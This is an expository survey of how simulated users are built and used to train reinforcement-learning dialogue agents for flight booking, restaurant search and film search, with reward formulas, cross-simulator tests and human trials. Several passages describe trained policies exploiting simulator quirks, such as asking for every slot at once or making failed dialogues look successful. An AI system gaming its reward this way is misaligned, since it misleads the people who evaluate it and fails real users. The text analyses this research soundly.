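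*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a typical list of eleven dialogue act types. One of them combines an implicit confirmation with a question, as in "You are looking for a restaurant. What type of food?" The user can object to the first sentence or answer the second. An explicit confirmation, such as "A restaurant, correct?", takes a separate turn.

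A simulated user that works with dialogue acts doesn't have to generate sentences or speech. The simplest one is the bigram model that Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini published in 1997. It is a table of how often each user act followed each system act in real dialogues, and the simulator samples its replies according to those frequencies. In their 2000 version, Levin and colleagues restricted the table to sensible pairs of acts. After a request for the date, for example, the simulated user gives the date with one probability and volunteers further details with another.

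Neither model represents a user goal, so a simulated caller who asks for a flight to London may ask for Paris in the next turn. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) describes bigram-based simulated users that continuously changed their goals and repeated themselves.

### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, trained policies at Cambridge University to book one-way flights. The system had to find out the departure city, destination, date and time. Each of these four slots could be unknown, known or confirmed, as in the cinema example, which gives 81 states. In every turn the system could ask for each slot, confirm it in either of the two ways or leave it out. That makes 255 possible turns, and hanging up brings the total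 to 256 actions.

The system received +20 once it had filled and confirmed all four slots, and −1 for every turn it took. A failed call received only the turn penalties. The researchers gave no points for partial completion, to avoid hinting at how to do the task. Deriu and colleagues note that rewards in this kind of training often depend only on success and the number of turns.

Under this formula, a booking made in six turns earns 20 − 6 = 14. A ten-turn attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 20p − 10 on average, and hanging up after one turn earns −1, so the attempt is worth making only if p is above 45 per cent. Someone who needs a flight would probably prefer a ten-turn attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success to having the system hang up.

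The penalty for each turn equals the value of five percentage points of success. Suppose the system is 96 per cent sure that it heard "Tuesday", and that asking "Tuesday, correct?" would catch any mistake. The question loses 1 point and gains 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 on average, so the best policy doesn't ask, and one caller in 25 gets the wrong day. In 2009, Schatzmann and Young gave 100 points for success, which would make the question worthwhile here because it would gain 4 points on average and still lose only 1. The ten-turn attempt would then beat hanging up at any chance of success above 9 per cent.

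Changing the numbers in the formula doesn't account for preferences that the formula leaves out. A turn with four questions gets the same penalty as a turn with one. Asking for something the caller has already said gets no larger penalty than asking for something new. A wrong booking scores the same as no booking after the same number of turns, although the caller has to cancel the wrong one.

In 1997, Walker and colleagues began to measure what callers care about with PARADISE, a method that predicts people's satisfaction ratings from task success and dialogue costs such as repetitions. According to Deriu and colleagues, only success and the number of repetitions had a significant effect in the first study. A later study covered 544 conversations with three spoken services, for email, voice dialling and train timetables, and added counts of interruptions, cancellations and requests for help.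 The formula still explained only about half of the variation in satisfaction. When the researchers fitted it to novices and applied it to experienced users, it explained 4 per cent.

### The first cross-simulator test

In their 2005 study, Schatzmann and colleagues examined how much a policy depends on the simulator used to train it. They built three simulators from the same 697 recorded dialogues between 97 people and four travel systems from Communicator, an American research programme. Two were the bigram model and Levin's model. The third, by Olivier Pietquin, extended Levin's model with a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. The researchers trained one policy on each simulator for 100,000 dialogues, and training ten times longer made no difference.

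For testing they used a more generous score, which gave 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and deducted 1 for every system turn. The standard test at the time ran each policy against the simulator it had trained on. All three policies did well, and even the one trained on the bigram model averaged 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best of the four handwritten Communicator systems in their real dialogues.

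Schatzmann and colleagues then tested each policy on the simulators it had not been trained on. This was the first cross-simulator test, and other researchers repeated it with newer simulators in 2018 and 2019. The score of the policy trained on the bigram model fell from 129.9 to 62.9 with Pietquin's simulated user, far below the scores of the good handwritten systems.

The cause was that in many states this policy only confirmed a detail implicitly, with the equivalent of "You're flying to London", and asked nothing. Callers in the recordings had often replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, so the bigram model did too, even when the turn contained nothing else. Pietquin's simulated user mostly stayed silent, as a real caller might if London was correct, so the policy could spend several turns this way and lose a point for each.

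The other two policies did well on every simulator, and the researchers concluded that a policy trained on a good simulator carries over to others. Part of the evidence came from the bigram simulator, but all three policies scored about the same there, so those results are weak evidence that the good policies generalize.

The cross-simulator test also missed the worst exploit, because none of the three simulators became less cooperative when asked for several slots at once. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four slots together. If the caller answers everything, the system needs one turn to ask, one to confirm and one to hang up, for a reward of 17. Asking for one slot at a time takes six turns and earns 14. Real callers, however, are likely to answer a question about four slots badly, be misheard or hang up. Across all states, the learned policies asked for more than 90 per cent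 of the slots they didn't yet know, while the handwritten systems asked for between 24 and 43 per cent.

Schatzmann and colleagues also used the recorded dialogues to test, without a simulator, whether dialogues closer to a learned policy had higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained on Pietquin's simulator, 0.21 for the one trained on Levin's and 0.16 for the one trained on the bigram model, and the last was not statistically significant. The cross-simulator test ranked the policies in the same order. But a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in scores, and no system in the recordings behaved like the learned policies, so the recordings cannot show how callers would have responded to the opening question.

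### A goal and a stack of things to say

A team building a new system can't use a simulator built from recordings, because it can't record dialogues until the system works and can't train the system until it has a simulator. In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues addressed this problem in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* with a simulated user that runs on handwritten rules and probabilities. This kind of user simulator became the most popular.

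The simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, which describe what the user wants, and requests, which are the facts the user wants to learn. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts the user still has to perform. New acts go on top (a push), and the user takes the next ones from the top (a pop).

In the example from the 2007 paper, the simulator draws a goal at random from the system's database. The constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the name, the address and the phone number. The simulator turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, then stacks them with "bye" at the bottom.

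| User's turn | Agenda, from the top | Popped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | inform bar; inform beer; inform central; request name; request address; request phone; bye | first two |
| 2 | negate, beer; inform cheap; inform central; request name; request address; request phone; bye | first |
| 3 | affirm; inform cheap; inform central; request name; request address; request phone; bye | first three |
| 4 | request phone; bye | first |
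| 5 | bye | last |

After the greeting, the user pops two acts, which amount to "I'm looking for a nice bar serving beer." The system mistakes "beer" for "wine", confirms a wine bar and asks for a price range. Each item in a system turn triggers one push. The user's goal doesn't include a price range, so the simulator adds a new constraint, "cheap", and pushes an act to inform the system of it. The simulator then pushes a correction of the wine mistake on top, so the user pops it first. The answer about price stays on the agenda for another turn, which gives the user a simple memory.

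The system then asks whether the user wants a bar that serves beer. The simulator pushes "affirm", and the user pops it together with the price and the area. The system suggests Murphy's on Main Square. This supplies the name and the address, so a clean-up step deletes the requests for them, leaving only the request for the phone number. The number of acts the user pops each time is random, with small numbers the most likely.

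Suppose the system had answered that no cheap central bar served beer. The simulator could then change its goal, for example by setting the drink to "don't care", or keep the goal as it was. The developers choose the probabilities of these options by hand. The resulting goal determines which acts the simulator pushes onto its agenda from then on.

Developers simulate mishearings such as "wine" with an error model, a separate program that corrupts some of the user's acts before the system receives them. The agenda always holds what the user means.

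At the end, a program checks the result against the goal. Murphy's matches every constraint and the user has all three facts, so the dialogue counts as a success. The system took five turns, including its greeting, so its reward is 20 − 5 = 15.

Schatzmann and colleagues used the simulator to train a POMDP system that gives tourist information. A POMDP system keeps probabilities over what the user might have said instead of settling on one interpretation. They used the +20 and −1 reward, which they called "arbitrary". The policy began with random acts, and its score levelled off at about 14 points after some 25,000 simulated dialogues.

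They then had 40 people hold 160 conversations with it. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of them, or 90.6 per cent, after an average of 5.59 turns. The training formula gives a reward of 0.906 × 20 − 5.59 = 12.5, close to the simulated 14, even though the speech recogniser made errors on nearly 30 per cent of the words. This score is slightly generous because turns were counted only up to the correct recommendation, and because every task had a solution, so nobody had to change their request. Still, the policy worked well with people, whereas developers who had handcrafted simulators before had not tested their policies on people.

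### Better in simulation, worse with people

Schatzmann and Young used the 160 recorded conversations, data the Cambridge group had previously lacked, to fit a second version of the simulator. This version estimates the probability of each push onto the agenda from the recordings, whereas the handwritten version uses rules that the group had refined over several months. They trained one policy on each version, with a reward of 100 points for success and −1 per turn. They trained a third on the fitted version with simulated noise that corrupted 25 per cent of the user's acts.

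In simulation, policies trained with noise scored more than ten points higher than policies trained without it when the test dialogues contained many errors. Then 36 people recruited from outside the group held two conversations with each of the three systems. The systems misread 28.3 per cent of the users' turns, close to the noise level in training, so the policy trained with noise should have done best. On partial completion, it beat the policy trained without noise on the same simulator, but it did worse on most other measures and people rated it lower. Schatzmann and Young concluded that simulation results "do not always carry over to real users". People had coped with recognition errors much better than the simulated users did.

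The simulations did predict one comparison correctly. In tests with people, the policy trained on the fitted simulator scored 83.15 points, and the policy trained on the handwritten one scored 72.21.

Both simulators predicted the scores themselves poorly. With few recognition errors, the three systems averaged about 80 points with people, while the handwritten simulator had predicted about 95 and the fitted one less than 60. The fitted simulator was further off, yet it produced the better policy. Schatzmann and Young suggest that a simulator for training should expose the agent to behaviour that it wouldn't find in the recordings, whereas one for testing should above all rank policies correctly.

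The trial also showed why having a program check a dialogue against the user's goal is stricter than asking the user. People who used the policy trained on the fitted simulator believed they had completed 97.2 per cent of their tasks, but they had actually completed 87.5 per cent. Some had forgotten to ask for facts on their task sheet, and some hadn't noticed that the recommended venue was wrong.

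Fitting the simulator to data limited its behaviour. The fitted version can add a constraint when the system asks about a new slot, but it can't relax one, so a simulated user who wants a cheap central beer bar never settles for anything else. The researchers acknowledged that real users do relax their constraints. Their trial couldn't show whether this difference mattered, because the database held exactly one matching venue for every task.

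### A public simulator for film tickets

In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) publicly released an agenda-based simulator for booking cinema tickets, which many later researchers used. (This is Xiujun Li of Microsoft Research, not the Jiwei Li of the 2016 chatbot.) They took the simulated users' goals from 280 dialogues by paid workers, and labelled the dialogues with 11 act types and 29 slots. The simulator can also turn its acts into sentences, mostly using templates.

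The simulator's error model can change the type of an act. It can also drop a slot, replace its value, or replace both the slot and its value. For example, the user's request for 9 pm might reach the agent as a request for 7 pm.

When the agent says it has booked the tickets, the simulator checks that nothing is left on the agenda and that the booking fits the constraints. Two published dialogues show what this check catches and misses. In the first, the user asks which theatre is available, and a handwritten agent replies, "How many tickets do you need?" The agent then books three tickets without naming the theatre or the time, and the simulator rightly records a failure.

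In the second dialogue, the user asks for tickets to *Zoolander 2* and the same agent asks which film they are interested in. The user repeats the title, and the dialogue counts as a success. An agent trained by reinforcement learning skipped the question and finished in five turns instead of eight. With 20 points for success and −1 per agent turn, it would score 15 and the other agent 12. The agent that skipped the redundant question scores higher only because it took fewer turns.

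The simulated users never change their goals. If no screening fits, an agent that correctly says so still fails, because it booked no ticket. Xiujun Li and colleagues acknowledge that one could count this as a success, but say that their choice hardly affects comparisons between algorithms. That is plausible, since every algorithm faces the same impossible goals. The choice matters more for what an agent learns, because the agent gets no more reward for correctly saying that a film is sold out than for booking the wrong film.

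The 2016 paper calls handwritten rules a "safe way" to train agents and warns against simulators learned entirely from data. An agent can exploit errors in a learned simulator to make failed dialogues look successful, so its policy seems better than it is. The Cambridge trial gives reason to doubt that rules are much safer, since the policy trained on the handwritten simulator did worst with people. Handwritten simulators also have quirks. In a simplified version of the film simulator, built for a film-search agent called KB-InfoBot, the simulated user often got the critics' rating wrong, and all the trained policies tended to ask for it several times.

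## The film-search agent that did best in simulation and poorly with people

The simulated users that kept getting the critics' rating wrong came from an experiment on how much of a dialogue agent can be trained with reinforcement learning. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016) built seven versions of KB-InfoBot with the same task and reward. Three ran entirely on handwritten rules. In the most ambitious version, neural networks learned both to interpret the user's messages and to choose the agent's questions. It did best with simulated users but lost its lead when people tried it.

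The user has a film in mind and knows some facts about it. In each turn, the agent either asks about one of six attributes (actor, director, age rating, critics' rating, genre and year of release) or ends the dialogue by showing a ranked list of five films. The medium-sized database holds 428 films. The researchers deleted 20 per cent of the values from the agent's copy to mimic the gaps in real databases, but the user might still know the deleted facts.

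The simulated user is a cut-down version of the agenda-based film simulator by Xiujun Li and colleagues, with only two types of act, request and inform. It picks a random film and a random set of attributes whose values it knows. It mentions some of these in its first message, then answers the agent's questions or replies that it doesn't know. A network trained on crowdsourced conversations turns each act into a sentence with gaps, and a program fills in the values. The simulator corrupts some values, so "Bill Murray" may become "Bill" or "Tom Cruise".

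### A reward for the film's place in the list

If the right film is in position r of the five, the agent receives

2 × (1 − (r − 1) ÷ 5)

The agent earns 2 if the film is first in its list, 1.2 if it is third and 0.4 if it is fifth. It gets −1 if the film isn't in the list or if the conversation reaches ten turns without an answer, and it loses 0.1 for every turn. A four-turn search therefore scores 1.6 if the film is first, 0.8 if it is third and −1.4 if the search fails.

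These numbers determine how long the agent should keep asking questions before it shows its list. Suppose the right film will be first in the list with probability p and missing from it otherwise. Showing the list now gives an average reward of 3p − 1, so another question, which carries a penalty of 0.1, is worthwhile if it raises p by more than about 3.3 percentage points. The order of the list also matters, since moving the right film from third place to first adds as much reward as eight turns take away.

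### Looking up films by probability

A program normally searches a database with an exact query, such as a request for all films with Bill Murray. Dhingra and colleagues call this a hard lookup. Their alternative, the soft lookup, gives every film a probability of being the one the user wants.

*DeepDialogue Tutorial Interspeech*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the task with three films. Suppose the user asks for a Bill Murray film, and the agent's language understanding gives "Bill Murray" a probability of 0.9 and "Nicole Kidman" 0.1. *Mad Max: Fury Road* has no actor listed, so it gets an equal share of the probability, one third. The other two films split the remaining two thirds in proportion to their actors' probabilities, which gives *Groundhog Day* 0.60 and *Australia* 0.07.

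The user then says the film came out in 1993, and the agent gives that year a probability of 0.9 and 2015 a probability of 0.1. It calculates shares for the year in the same way, multiplies each film's two shares, and rescales the products to add up to one.

| Film | Actor | Year | After "Bill Murray" | After "1993" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Groundhog Day* | Bill Murray | 1993 | 60% | 89% |
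| *Australia* | Nicole Kidman | missing | 7% | 5.5% |
| *Mad Max: Fury Road* | missing | 2015 | 33% | 5.5% |

If the user probably doesn't know an attribute, the shares for that attribute become more equal, so the attribute has little effect on the result. Multiplying the shares treats the attributes as unrelated. The researchers admit that this is a strong assumption, but it means the agent doesn't have to learn a separate probability for every film.

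The soft lookup is most useful when the agent is unsure what the user said. Suppose a garbled message leaves the agent with a probability of 0.55 for "Bill Murray" and 0.45 for "Nicole Kidman". A hard lookup takes the more likely name and returns only *Groundhog Day*, as it would if the probability were 0.9. The soft lookup gives the three films probabilities of 37, 30 and 33 per cent, so the agent has good reason to ask another question.

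### What each version could learn

The handwritten language-understanding component searches the user's message for words that match a value in the database and raises the probability of any value it finds. If the agent has asked about an attribute and the answer contains no match, the component marks the attribute as unknown to the user.

The rule-based agents combine handwritten language understanding with a handwritten policy, which roughly asks about the attribute it is least sure of and stops when the uncertainty is low enough. The RL agents keep the handwritten language understanding but learn the policy. RL-Soft, which uses the soft lookup, chooses actions using 13 numbers that summarise its uncertainty about each attribute and the film, along with its own previous action. RL-Hard uses its uncertainty about the attributes and the number of films that match the query.

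The fully learned agent, E2E (for "end-to-end"), also learns to interpret messages. It has a separate network for each attribute, and each network takes as input counts of the words and word pairs in the user's message. The soft lookup allows these networks to learn from the reward. A small change in the probability of "Bill Murray" slightly changes the probability of each film, so training can trace the reward back to the network that processed the message. With a hard lookup, the same change usually makes no difference to the result, so the network has nothing to learn from.

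E2E could not learn from the reward alone. With random parameters it nearly always failed, and the reward didn't distinguish bad questions from a bad list of films. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate a rule-based agent, for 500 updates of 128 simulated dialogues each. During reinforcement learning, E2E sampled the five films according to their probabilities, so that the reward could make successful lists more likely, just as it did successful questions.

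### The simulated results

Dhingra and colleagues tested each version on 5,000 simulated dialogues. These are the results for the medium database.

| Agent | Lookup | Success | Turns | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | none | 77% | 5.05 | 0.74 |
| Rules | hard | 73% | 3.65 | 0.75 |
| Rules | soft | 76% | 3.94 | 0.83 |
| Learned policy | none | 76% | 3.32 | 0.87 |
| Learned policy (RL-Hard) | hard | 75% | 3.07 | 0.86 |
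| Learned policy (RL-Soft) | soft | 80% | 3.37 | 0.98 |
| Fully learned (E2E) | soft | 83% | 3.27 | 1.10 |

RL-Hard finished fastest because it learned to answer too soon. It tended to show its list as soon as few films matched, even if they were the wrong ones, because it couldn't tell from a short list of matches whether it had understood the user. The reward formula didn't encourage this haste. RL-Soft took 0.3 turns longer on average, which lowered its reward by 0.03, but its extra five points of success added about 0.15. The net gain of 0.12 is the gap between the two agents in the table. Another question would often have raised RL-Hard's reward, but it had no way to tell when.

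E2E had the highest success rate and the highest reward. When the researchers made the simulated user's sentences more random, so that more answers had nothing to do with the question, every agent's reward fell, but E2E's fell least because it could adjust its language understanding to the noise. The 2016 version of the paper ended with these simulated results and concluded that the gain from training was especially high when user inputs were noisy.

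### 433 conversations with people

The 2017 revision added a test with people and put "Towards" at the start of the title. The researchers recruited subjects from their own institutions, and each subject held around 20 typed conversations. For each conversation, the subject received a film from the medium database and some facts about it, and the software picked one of four agents at random: RL-Hard, RL-Soft, E2E or the rule-based agent with the soft lookup.

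RL-Soft succeeded in 74 per cent of its conversations with people, compared with 80 per cent in simulation. The rule-based agent had a similar success rate but took more turns. E2E, which had ranked first in simulation, did worse than both, with a success rate about the same as RL-Hard's and longer conversations.

Dhingra and colleagues saw the small drop for RL-Soft as a sign of minimal overfitting. The four agents shared 433 conversations, about 108 each, so the measured 74 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. That is consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of 14 points. The margin is probably wider, because conversations with the same person are not independent.

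### Was it the vocabulary?

The researchers blamed E2E's poor result on the simulator's limited language. E2E's input is counts of 3,078 words and word pairs collected from the simulator's sentence generator and the film database, so it has no input for any other word a person types. The simulated sentences were also far from ordinary English. One published example is "i am looking for a moviename with director khan", in which "moviename" is the database's label for a film title.

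Dhingra and colleagues add that E2E was the most prone to overfitting because it had the most trainable components. Each of its six language networks has three sets of connections between 3,078 inputs and 100 internal units, so the six together have more than 5.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 11,000 in RL-Soft's whole policy. All of E2E's numbers were fitted to the simulator's sentences, while RL-Soft's policy received only the 13 uncertainty figures and its own last action.

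The researchers also used the simulator to choose the agent's design, which hid the problem during development. They considered a more sophisticated way of reading the user's messages, which might have helped with people, but found that it brought no improvement because the simulated users had such a small vocabulary.

Unknown words are a plausible explanation but can't be the only one, because the handwritten language understanding ignores them too. If someone says that a film came out in "the early nineties", it finds no matching year and records that the user doesn't know. And since E2E's list includes word pairs from the database, it should recognize "Bill Murray" in any sentence. More likely, E2E had come to depend on the simulator's stock phrases around a name or a year, and people didn't use them. The longer conversations fit this account, because an answer that E2E can't interpret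 leaves its probabilities almost unchanged, so asking again can still be useful.

Wording wasn't the only difference between the simulated users and the human subjects. To imitate users who misremember a film, the researchers offered subjects several values for an attribute and let them choose any one. In the simulator, developers set the error rates, and the published code, *KB InfoBot*, has separate settings for the chance that the simulated user garbles a value, swaps it for another or doesn't know it. If the subjects made a different mixture of errors, E2E might have done worse even if they had typed exactly like the simulator. All the agents needed more turns with people than in simulation, so something about the people made the task harder for every agent.

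The evidence linking the number of trainable parts to overfitting also comes from a single agent, because E2E was the only one of the four that learned to interpret language. Training the policy alone did no visible harm, since RL-Soft and the rule-based agent had similar success rates. The test can't separate the effect of having millions of parameters from the effect of learning to read from artificial sentences, so a small network trained on the same sentences might have failed in the same way.

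Recruiting colleagues could bias the results in either direction. People who work near dialogue researchers may know to type short, plain answers. If so, the public would have given E2E even more trouble. But colleagues may also be more likely than the public to test a system with unusual phrasing.

A cleaner experiment would change only the wording. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, applies this principle to modern simulated users. It notes that telling a simulated user to be vaguer also changes the user's knowledge, goals and behaviour. The researchers instead let the simulated user write its message as usual, then mark some sentences as inaudible before the agent reads them, so any fall in success must come from the lost text. The equivalent for KB-InfoBot would have been to run the sentences that people typed through both the handwritten and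 the learned language understanding, and count how often each recovered the right value.

### Launching with the simpler agent

Dhingra and colleagues still wanted to use E2E because it had adapted best to noise in simulation, and they hoped it could adapt to individual users in the same way. They proposed launching the service with RL-Soft, which works reasonably well from the start, and training E2E on RL-Soft's conversations with the user. As E2E learned how that person talks, the service would gradually switch to it.

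The plan requires E2E to learn quickly, a problem the researchers left for future work. Its imitation stage alone used 64,000 simulated dialogues, far more than one person will ever have with a film-search agent. The 2022 book *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* cautions that reinforcement learning may still need more conversations with users than a real service can practically collect. The reward would also be harder to obtain, since users would have to tell the agent whether the right film was in the list.

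## Policies trained on one simulator and tested on others

The KB-InfoBot team discovered E2E's weakness only when people typed to it. Testing on a second simulator would have given a warning without human testers, provided that a policy's score on an unfamiliar simulator helps to predict its score with people. Few researchers took up the cross-simulator test that Schatzmann and colleagues ran in 2005. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) lists ten earlier simulator studies, only three of which ran the test. Two of the three, from 2018 and 2019, also had people talk to the trained policies, so we can compare the test with human results.

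### A simulated caller learned from recordings

In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) compared Cambridge's agenda-based simulator with a sequence-to-sequence simulator trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues between people and a spoken restaurant guide.

Each simulated call starts with a random goal that includes a type of food with probability 0.66, an area with probability 0.62 and a price range with probability 0.58, matching the frequencies in the recordings. After every system turn, a program lists the acts the system used, the facts the caller is still waiting for, the details the system got wrong and the caller's constraints. The network's encoder processes these lists for the whole call so far, and its decoder generates the caller's next sentence, with placeholders for values such as "Spanish"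 or "north". The decoder samples its words, so the same situation can produce different sentences.

Callers who changed their minds made the recordings harder to use, because the labels gave only the goal each caller ended up with. One caller wanted Eritrean food in the south, found there was none and switched to Spanish. A network trained with the final label would learn that people who want Spanish food begin by asking for Eritrean. Kreyssig and colleagues therefore worked backwards through each recording to reconstruct what the caller wanted at every turn.

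They then trained five policies on each simulator from different random starts, with the usual reward of +20 for success and −1 per turn. Calls could last at most 25 turns. These are the average success rates over 1,000 test dialogues per policy.

| Trained on | Training dialogues | Tested on agenda-based simulator | Tested on learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
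| Agenda-based simulator | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Learned simulator | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Learned simulator | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

A policy can score worse on a new simulator because it has overfitted to the old one or because the new one is harder for every policy. Comparing policies on the same test simulator separates the two explanations. Policies trained on the learned simulator succeeded on it 96.6 per cent of the time, so it was clearly manageable, but the success rate of the agenda-trained policies was 51 points lower.

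The agenda-trained policies seem to have failed on the learned simulator by getting stuck, not by finishing quickly with the wrong restaurant. Their reward there averaged −7.6. Success earned them an average of 0.455 × 20 = 9.1 points per call, so they must have lost 16.7 points per call to turns. If their successful calls took about seven turns, as calls did for the policies trained on that simulator, and every failed call ran to the limit of 25, the average would be 0.455 × 7 + 0.545 × 25 = 16.8 turns, which is close to that loss.

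Kreyssig and colleagues don't explain what the policies got stuck on. One possible cause is that the agenda-based simulator gives the policy its dialogue acts directly, while a handwritten program has to extract them from the learned simulator's sentences. A policy that had never encountered the program's mistakes in training might keep asking for something the caller had already said.

Results also depended heavily on the random start. The best of the five agenda-trained policies reached 71.5 per cent on the learned simulator, 26 points above their average, although all five were nearly perfect on the simulator they had trained on. A team that trained only one policy could have drawn quite different conclusions about its simulator.

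The policies trained on the learned simulator showed a milder kind of overfitting. As training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, their success rose from 95.4 to 96.6 per cent on that simulator and fell from 97.3 to 94.0 per cent on the agenda-based one. The fall occurred for all five random starts. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the longer training taught the policies to exploit shortcomings of the learned simulator. Longer training didn't hurt the agenda-trained policies in the same way, but their success on the learned simulator was only 42.3 per cent, so it had much less room to fall.

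### Fifty-one points in simulation, three with people

Kreyssig and colleagues next paid crowdworkers to talk to four policies through a commercial speech recogniser. Among the policies trained on each simulator, they chose the one that had done best on the learned simulator and the one that had done best on the agenda-based simulator. Each policy held 250 dialogues.

| Trained on | Chosen as best on | Success with people | Standard error |
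|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Learned simulator | 91.8% | 1.7 |
| Learned simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 93.4% | 1.6 |
| Agenda-based simulator | Learned simulator | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 88.5% | 2.0 |

The standard error of a success rate p measured over n dialogues, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a 90 per cent success rate over 250 dialogues, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 250) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two policies is larger, about 2.5 points, so most of the differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

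Pooling the two policies trained on each simulator gives 92.6 per cent for the learned simulator and 89.3 per cent for the agenda-based one. The gap of 3.4 points has a standard error of 1.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. Both figures account for random variation in the dialogues but not in the random starts, which had made a large difference in simulation.

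The cross-simulator test may have identified the better training simulator, but it greatly exaggerated the advantage. Results on the learned simulator suggested that the agenda-trained policies would fail about half their callers, but about nine in ten callers said they had succeeded.

Some of the discrepancy could come from the human test. The crowdworkers judged for themselves whether the call had succeeded, and in Schatzmann and Young's 2009 trial people had overrated their success by about ten points. Every goal in the 2018 human test was achievable, so no caller had to change a request. If the agenda-trained policies had trouble with changed requests in simulation, that trouble would not have shown up in the human test. Real callers may also have worked around problems that the learned simulator couldn't, for example by rephrasing a request.

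Kreyssig and colleagues saw another sign of overfitting in the human results. For both training simulators, the policy chosen by testing on the other simulator did better with people than the one chosen by testing on the training simulator. But the differences are 1.6 and 1.5 points, both well within the error. The policy with the highest human score, 93.4 per cent, had trained for only 1,000 dialogues, which at least fits the idea that longer training did not help.

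### Six simulators and six agents

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison on restaurant search and booking. They built six simulated users that differ in how they choose their next act and how they word it. Three follow a handwritten agenda, and the other three use a neural network trained on 1,310 recorded dialogues from MultiWOZ.

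Some simulated users word their sentences by filling in expert-written templates, and others retrieve a sentence that a real user typed in a similar situation. The remaining two generate sentences with a network. One of them follows the agenda, and the other is a single network that chooses the act and writes the sentence.

Shi and colleagues trained six agents, one with each simulated user. All had the same design and the same reward: +1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each additional turn. The agents' input, much like E2E's, included counts of the words in the user's latest message, so a policy could come to depend on its simulator's phrasing.

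Each agent then had 200 dialogues with each of the six simulated users and talked to 100 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers said whether the agent had solved their problem, and a partial solution counted as half. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The first column of scores comes from a separate run of 100 dialogues, so the agent trained on the agenda simulator with recorded sentences has two slightly different scores for that simulator.

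| Simulated user in training | Same simulator | Agenda, recorded sentences | Learned, templates | Average of all six | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98.3 | 54.0 | 98.5 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Agenda, recorded sentences | 92.5 | 90.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0 | 78.5 | 98.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8 | 23.0 | 99.0 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
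| Learned, recorded sentences | 96.5 | 23.0 | 96.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Learned, one network | 79.8 | 23.5 | 73.0 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

The agent trained on the agenda simulator with templates had the best score on its own simulator, 98.3 per cent. Its score fell to 54.0 per cent when the simulated user followed the same kind of agenda but spoke in recorded sentences. It scored 81.4 per cent with people.

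More varied wording seems to have helped the agent trained on recorded sentences, whose simulated user had a vocabulary of 383 words, compared with 180 for the template version. But vocabulary can't fully explain the results, because the simulated user with generated sentences had only 159 words, and the agent trained with it did almost as well with people (90.4 per cent). Volunteers rated the generated sentences less fluent than the templates, so perhaps that agent learned to cope with awkward messages.

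A common way to choose among agents is to compare their scores on the simulators they trained on. To see how well this works, one can rank the six agents by simulated score and by human score and calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents. The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The agent trained on the agenda with templates ranks first on its own simulator and fourth with people, a squared difference of 9. The squared differences for all six agents add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180 ÷ 210 = 0.14. With the 200-dialogue results in place of the separate run, it is −0.09. A score on the training simulator therefore gave almost no information about which agent people would find most useful.

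For the average over all six simulators, the squared rank differences add up to 6, and the correlation is 0.83. Two random orderings of six agents would agree at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. The correlation is still fragile, because the human scores have margins of five to seven points and the agents that people ranked third and fourth are only 0.9 points apart. If those two swapped places, the correlation would become 0.94 for the six-simulator average and 0.31 for the training simulator.

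The average was also much better at ordering the agents than at predicting their scores. The agent trained on learned acts and recorded sentences had an average of 57.3 per cent, but scored 82.3 with people. Testing on a single unfamiliar simulator would have been even riskier. With the simulated user that had learned acts and recorded sentences, the agent trained on learned acts and templates scored 97.5 per cent, and the agent trained on the agenda with generated sentences scored 96.5. People preferred the second agent by 12 points.

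### The request that learned users rarely made

Agents trained on agenda-based simulators succeeded with learned simulators 77 to 98.5 per cent of the time, while agents trained on learned simulators succeeded with agenda-based ones only 20 to 35.5 per cent of the time. Kreyssig and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2018, when training on a learned simulator carried over well to an agenda-based one. So learning a simulator from data doesn't by itself make it better or worse for training.

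Shi and colleagues looked for the cause by counting how often each kind of simulated user performed each of seven acts. One act was "anything else", asking for another restaurant after the agent has recommended one. The agenda contained an explicit rule for this, but the learned simulators had nothing comparable and made the request less often. Agents trained on them had less practice with it, so they did worse when real users asked. An agent without that practice might respond by repeating the first restaurant's details.

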